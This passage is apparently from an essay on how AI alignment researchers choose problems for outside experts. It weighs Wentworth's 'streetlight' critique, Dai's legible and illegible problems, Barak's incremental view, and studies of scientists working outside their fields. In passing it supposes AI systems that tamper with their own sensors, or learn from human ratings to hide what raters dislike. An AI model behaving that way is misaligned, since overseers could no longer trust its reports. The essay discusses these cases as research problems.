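An AI model can already do the algebra for the example of the lying adviser and his fine, so that step doesn't need an economist. The algebra doesn't show whether the example fits an AI system. If AI keeps getting better at precise questions, perhaps outside experts should now concentrate on choosing and stating problems, and let AI solve them.

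*Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal on Manifund, argues that theoretical AI safety is shorter on good definitions and conjectures than on solutions. It suggests writing conjectures in Lean now and using a lot of AI computing power on them later. It also advises people to write the definitions and theorem statements without AI help, as practice for a time when models may be less trustworthy about what a definition means.

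A FAQ for mathematicians by the forum user alkjash, written with help from Claude and ChatGPT, presents the change as good news. It says language models can now handle the matrix multiplication, while people can add "research taste", which alkjash thinks nobody has more of than mathematicians. The claim is flattering to mathematicians and comes with no evidence, but the FAQ also describes a mechanism that supports it. Companies train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. A program can check a proof but not whether a definition of honesty is the right one, so this kind of training should improve models' ability to solve problems faster than their ability to choose problems and definitions.

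alkjash adds that mathematicians have written problems for machines before. Together with AI companies they built many of the test sets that labs use to measure mathematical ability, and alkjash thinks these helped to make the models good at mathematics. The same people could write test problems for alignment. They would need to do better than the Lean theorems about debate, since a model that trains on empty statements will become good at proving empty statements.

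One reason to doubt this division of labour is that AI can write problems too. Fable filled 200 pages in a night, and although Levine chose the fields and tests for the audit, a model applied the tests. Another participant in the thread thought that models doing research already show some of the taste that people claim for themselves. No one has tested whether experts prefer human-written alignment problems to machine-written ones, though the experiment would be inexpensive.

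AI may also be less able to solve well-posed problems than this argument assumes. Alignment has had a few such problems for some time, yet ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is still open, and an entrant in ARC's estimation contest got no significant improvement from an AI system working alone. These are only two problems, and the newest models have had little time to work on them. But OpenAI's ten successes are a selected sample, because the company chose which results to publish.

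It may also be impossible to choose problems well without trying to solve them. ARC found the flaws in two earlier versions of its conjecture by working on them. One participant in the thread said that mathematicians value a proof less than the techniques discovered while looking for it. An expert who leaves the solving to AI would lose the experience that teaches her which questions are good.

AI could also help by testing new conjectures. If a model proves one in ten minutes, the conjecture probably failed to capture what its author was worried about, and she can revise it the same day. Sol's audit, which checked whether the problems were still open and found an error in a published proof, was a step toward this kind of testing. The author would still have to work out what the easy proof exploited and whether her revision better captures her original concern.

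That last judgement requires knowing what the concern is. Entry problems were supposed to let an outside expert work without fully understanding what makes alignment hard. The problems that require the least understanding are also the easiest to give to an AI, so if AI does become reliable at solving them, the professor of complexity theory will have to learn more about alignment before she can contribute.

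## Whether the problems outsiders can solve are the ones that matter

Anyone who writes an entry problem has to leave something out, and the missing part may be what makes alignment hard. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compares most of the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He thinks most alignment researchers work on whatever is easy to see, and that little of their work is likely to affect whether humanity survives.

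### How researchers drift towards easy problems

Wentworth's main explanation holds even if everyone acts sensibly. Suppose Alice and Bob are new to alignment. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress, but they can hardly measure whether it matters.

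Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. Each year, 10% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one have results to show. Only people with results are funded for another year, regardless of which problem is more important. After one year, 5 people are left on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one. After two years, perhaps one is left on the hard problem and about 32 on the easy one.

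Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from hard problems. His third character, Carol, is studying how to get the truth from an AI that might tamper with its own sensors. She briefly wonders whether she could do without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. Later she finds a reason for doing so, such as that the easier version is still useful progress. One reviewer of the post called this kind of argument "armchair psychologizing", and Wentworth apologised for it. His point about funding holds even if he is wrong about Carol's motives.

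Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone can feasibly point newcomers at the parts of alignment that matter. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, he guesses that this is because people are unwilling to live with an unresolved question for years, or to keep a large problem in view while making progress on it. They may also be overconfident, or not clever enough. He admits that he might be deluded. His *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) adds that people who work on the important problems are less likely to get funding, jobs, mentors and collaborators.

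Applied to entry problems, the argument has seven steps:

1. Newcomers who soon have something to show stay in alignment, and most of the others leave.
2. People get something to show faster on easy problems than on hard ones.
3. So the field gathers around easy problems, whether or not they matter.
4. Solving the easy problems would do little to reduce the risk from AI.
5. So most of the field works on problems that matter little.
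6. Entry problems are easy, because their authors write them for newcomers.
7. So most entry problems matter little.

Wentworth's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that solving the easy problems would do little to reduce the risk. He grants that the easy problems could be the right ones even if his account of funding is correct. In this post he assumes they are not, and refers readers to his earlier series and to Nate Soares's criticism of other groups' plans. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that a problem's popularity is poor evidence of its importance.

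The claim that entry problems are easy is also doubtful, since they have to be easy to start on but may be very hard to solve. A complexity theorist could start on ARC's no-coincidence conjecture today and still have no results in ten years. Funders might drop her as quickly as they would have dropped Alice.

Wentworth's remedy is to recruit outside experts. He blames the drift mostly on university effective altruism clubs, which he says have supplied the field with fairly ordinary science undergraduates. He thinks progress on the core problems takes roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, and that physicists who understand those problems tend to see right away how to approach them. He would also like these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the current field. He gives no figures for these claims, and a reviewer objected that he was wrong about the technical background of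 MATS fellows.

### Problems that company leaders understand

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem "legible" if the company leaders and policymakers who decide when to release an AI system understand it well enough that they probably won't allow a release while it is unsolved. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow a release anyway.

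Suppose an AI system will cause a disaster unless somebody first solves two problems, A and B. The company's leaders understand only A. Researchers will solve A in five years and B in eight, so the company releases the system in year five and the disaster follows. If more researchers join the work on A and solve it in three years, the disaster comes two years sooner. If somebody instead gets the leaders to understand B, the company waits until year eight to release the system. Dai concludes that making an obscure problem clear is almost as good as solving it, and that work on problems everybody already understands may do harm.

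His examples of legible problems include stopping a model from helping terrorists. He left illegible ones out of the post because he expected most readers to dismiss them, but soon listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research.

A legible problem is not the same as a well-posed one. The table gives a rough example of each combination.

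| | A referee can judge a solution | A referee cannot judge a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders might delay a release over it | How often does this model give usable help with a biological weapon? | How can developers stop a model from misleading people? |
| Leaders would not delay a release over it | Is ARC's no-coincidence conjecture true? | How good at philosophy does an AI system need to be? |

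Dai's argument therefore counts most against the entry problems in the top left, which companies already have good reasons to work on, and not against entry problems in general. Someone who turns a vague philosophical worry into a question outsiders can understand is doing some of the work Dai values most. He had long wanted more philosophers in alignment, yet he felt bad when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on it. He later concluded that he had really wanted philosophers to work on the illegible problems.

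Several commenters doubted that leaders delay releases even for problems they understand. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Dai replied to a similar objection that his argument would still apply to whichever problems do delay a release. This saves the argument but narrows it, because few of the problems alignment researchers have written for outsiders would delay a release.

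The commenter who cited the Pentagon contract also suggested that the problems leaders understand may usually be the important ones. If so, Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent work to fruitless work. The commenter didn't claim to know this, but wanted evidence and concrete examples.

### In defence of tractable problems

Alice chose the important problem and made no progress. A researcher who has no way to check her ideas against the world may not notice when she is wrong, which is why Aaronson advises people to start wherever they can make progress. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, makes a related argument in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He expects future AI systems to be largely bigger versions of present ones, so he doubts that a safety method will work on them if it shows no sign of working now.

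Barak also doubts that one brilliant idea will make AI safe. He expects something more like computer security, where people rely on many imperfect layers of defence and put them in place slowly. For example, weaknesses in MD5, a function for checking that nobody had altered a file, were public by 1996. Practical attacks followed in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020. If AI safety is like this, many modest problems matter, and outsiders could solve some of them.

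This is a good reply if future systems fail in ways that resemble present failures. But in ARC's vault example, the camera doesn't show the failure, so work that assumes the camera is accurate doesn't help. Barak and Wentworth disagree about how much of the danger comes from hidden failures, and nobody can settle that by studying how researchers choose their problems.

The reviewer who objected to the remark about MATS also thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just sensible attention to what people can solve. Suppose solving a hard problem would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a researcher has one chance in a thousand of solving it. On average she cuts the risk by 0.01 points. If solving an easy problem would cut the risk by only 0.1 points but she has an even chance of solving it, she cuts the risk by 0.05 points on average, five times as much.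 But if solving the easy problem wouldn't reduce the risk at all, her better odds don't help. The reviewer and Wentworth therefore still disagree about whether the easy problems are worth a little or nothing.

A narrow problem may also matter to people who disagree about everything else. An expert might give each of three unrelated research agendas a 10 per cent chance of being right. If all three depend on the answer to the same question, there is a 27 per cent chance that the answer matters. If the agendas are variants of one idea, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance is closer to 10 per cent. Work on easy problems can also prepare people for hard ones. According to Dai, Paul Christiano has argued that people may have to align current models before they can learn to align much stronger ones.

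Wentworth replies, in a comment on Dai's post, that progress on the legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. His main example is training models on human ratings, which may teach them to hide whatever the raters would dislike. If he is right, solving a problem shared by several agendas could still do harm.

Those who dismiss tractable work would be more convincing if anybody had a good record of picking the problems that matter. Wentworth treats eliciting latent knowledge as one of the hard core problems. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses strong scepticism about Christiano's later work on heuristic arguments, which grew out of it, on the grounds that almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and not from theory. Informed people can thus disagree about whether a line of research is central or unpromising. Dai says that some of the problems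 he has tried to explain over the years have become more legible, but this is his own account.

If nobody can reliably pick the important problems, the people who write entry problems can't either. That uncertainty is a reason to support many kinds of work and to ask each writer to argue that their problem matters, but it doesn't show that the easy problems are good ones.

### Whether incentives cause the drift

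The researcher Leo Gao argued in a comment on Wentworth's post that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. On this view, alignment is like those other fields. Its researchers drift towards safe topics because they need papers and grants, and they would do so whatever problems were available.

There is similar evidence from the rest of science. FQxI's *Risky Business* (2026), an article from an institute that supports research on foundational questions, describes a study in which James Evans of the University of Chicago and his colleagues identified which of 41 million papers had been produced with help from AI. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many articles as others and advanced faster in their careers, but the AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. AI may not have made these researchers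 more productive, since ambitious people may have adopted it first, but the study does show that a scientist can do very well on familiar topics.

Companies have incentives too. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company consulting two safety researchers. One thinks alignment is very hard and that no company should race to build powerful AI. The other's views leave some room for racing, so the head adopts them as the company's official position and keeps racing. The version of those views that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than the original.

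Gao's explanation suggests that sponsors could reverse the drift by paying for different things. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge was a small test of this, since ARC paid for failed proposals if they failed in an interesting way. The prizes drew many people to a hard problem, but they seem to have added few new ideas, as one would expect if difficulty as well as incentives keeps people away.

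A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* gave a third explanation, that MIRI's admission of defeat made its whole line of research look hopeless to others. That fits the timing of MIRI's decline, but it can't explain why newcomers who have barely heard of MIRI also choose easier problems.

### Two studies of scientists who leave their own field

Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied InnoCentive, a website that began at the drug company Eli Lilly. Companies post research problems there, most of which their own laboratories have failed to solve, and anyone can send in a solution. For each problem, the company's scientists and InnoCentive's staff write a two- or three-page statement that people from other fields can follow. It gives the criteria for a solution, a deadline and a prize, which was typically about $25,000.

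The 166 problems in the study came from 26 companies. On average, about 240 people read the details of each problem and ten submitted solutions. The companies accepted solutions to 49 of the problems, or 30 per cent.

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and got complete answers from 320. Each rated how far the problem was from their own field, from 1 (inside the field) to 7 (outside it). People who gave higher ratings were more likely to have won, even after adjustment for hours worked and for who chose to enter. Each step on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent. That estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Without the people who had worked in teams, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

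Most entrants were also closer to the problems than "outsider" suggests. On average they rated the problems 2.9 on a scale where 4 marked the boundary of their own field. About two thirds had a doctorate, and nearly three quarters of the winners built at least partly on existing solutions, their own or other people's. One company couldn't understand a finding in its toxicology research until a specialist in protein crystallography explained it with methods common in her field. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that distance stops helping beyond some point, and that people with nothing to offer didn't enter.

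Ryan Hill and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in "The pivot penalty in research" (*Nature*, 2025). They analysed millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals a scientist cites in a new paper with those the scientist cited in earlier ones. The pivot score is 0 if the scientist cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if the journals are entirely different. A scientist who used to cite journals X and Y equally and now cites Y and Z equally scores 0.5.

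Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. About 7 per cent of the papers with the smallest pivots reached that level, compared with about 2 per cent of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but objected that Hill and colleagues had said little about the benefits of changing direction and that journals are an imperfect substitute for fields. The reviewer added that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty.

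The two studies don't conflict, mainly because InnoCentive solvers started with a problem that a company needed solved and a statement of what would count as a solution. They only had to supply a method, whereas a scientist who changes fields alone has to choose a question, learn what the field already knows and persuade its referees that the result matters.

The studies also take different points of view, the company's and the scientist's. A company needs only one good solution. If each of ten entrants has a 3.5 per cent chance of solving a problem, the company has about a 30 per cent chance of getting an answer, but each entrant will almost certainly fail. Of the 993 people who submitted solutions to InnoCentive, 59 won anything. Posting a problem to outsiders can therefore benefit a company even when moving to a new field is a bad choice for the average scientist.

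Among the attempts in alignment, ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge is closest to InnoCentive, since ARC wants the answer and a program scores the entries. A company using InnoCentive could test a proposed solution in its laboratory, but ARC couldn't test a proposal for getting the truth from a superintelligent system. The problems on Levine's list are clearly stated, but usually nobody is waiting for the answers, so a mathematician who solves one may still have to find someone who can use the result.

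A company also has to separate a problem from everything around it before posting it. Jeppesen and Lakhani borrow Herbert Simon's distinction between "well-structured" and "ill-structured" problems. The parts of a well-structured problem interact in ways that people understand, so specialists can work on them separately. In an ill-structured problem, the interactions are unknown and nobody has definite criteria for a solution. Alignment may be ill-structured. For instance, one part of a mind may be able to override or rewrite another, so a correct account of one part could be misleading about the whole. If so, outsiders could solve many of the pieces without making an AI system safe.

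Neither study measured whether the problems were worth solving. Jeppesen and Lakhani didn't know how the companies chose which problems to post, and they acknowledge that the companies may have withheld their most important ones. Hill and colleagues counted citations. In alignment, citations would partly measure a problem's popularity, which Wentworth distrusts.

### Checks before publishing a problem

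These disagreements do suggest some checks that an author could make before offering a problem to outsiders.

1. Name someone who needs the answer, and say what that person would do differently with it. The companies on InnoCentive could do this, and so can the authors of a safety case when they tie a problem to a claim that nobody can yet defend.
2. List every assumption that made the problem tractable, and check whether the original difficulty survives each one. Carol loses hers when she assumes that the sensors are accurate. In the example of the lying adviser, the difficulty disappears when the listener can check a fact without help.
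3. Ask a researcher who rejects the agenda behind the problem whether he or she would still want the answer.
4. Ask whether a solution would lead a company to release a system sooner. If it would, say which dangers would still be open and whether the company's leaders know about them.
5. Look for some trace of the problem in current models. If it can arise only in much more capable systems, say what evidence would show that it is real.
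6. Fix the criterion and leave the method open. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea to within a stated accuracy. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, insisted that only astronomy could work, but the clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem with a clock. ARC runs the risk of excluding a Harrison when it redesigns its contest to give methods other than sampling a better chance.
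7. Show a draft to two or three people from the field in question, and ask each to restate the problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani think outsiders may be as useful for defining a problem as for solving it. If the restatements differ, the problem is not yet well-posed.

Jeppesen and Lakhani point out that when nobody solves a posted problem, the company may have overlooked how the problem's parts interact or conceived it in a way that allows no solution. Someone whose list of alignment problems gets no good answers should therefore check the problem statements before concluding that the experts weren't interested.
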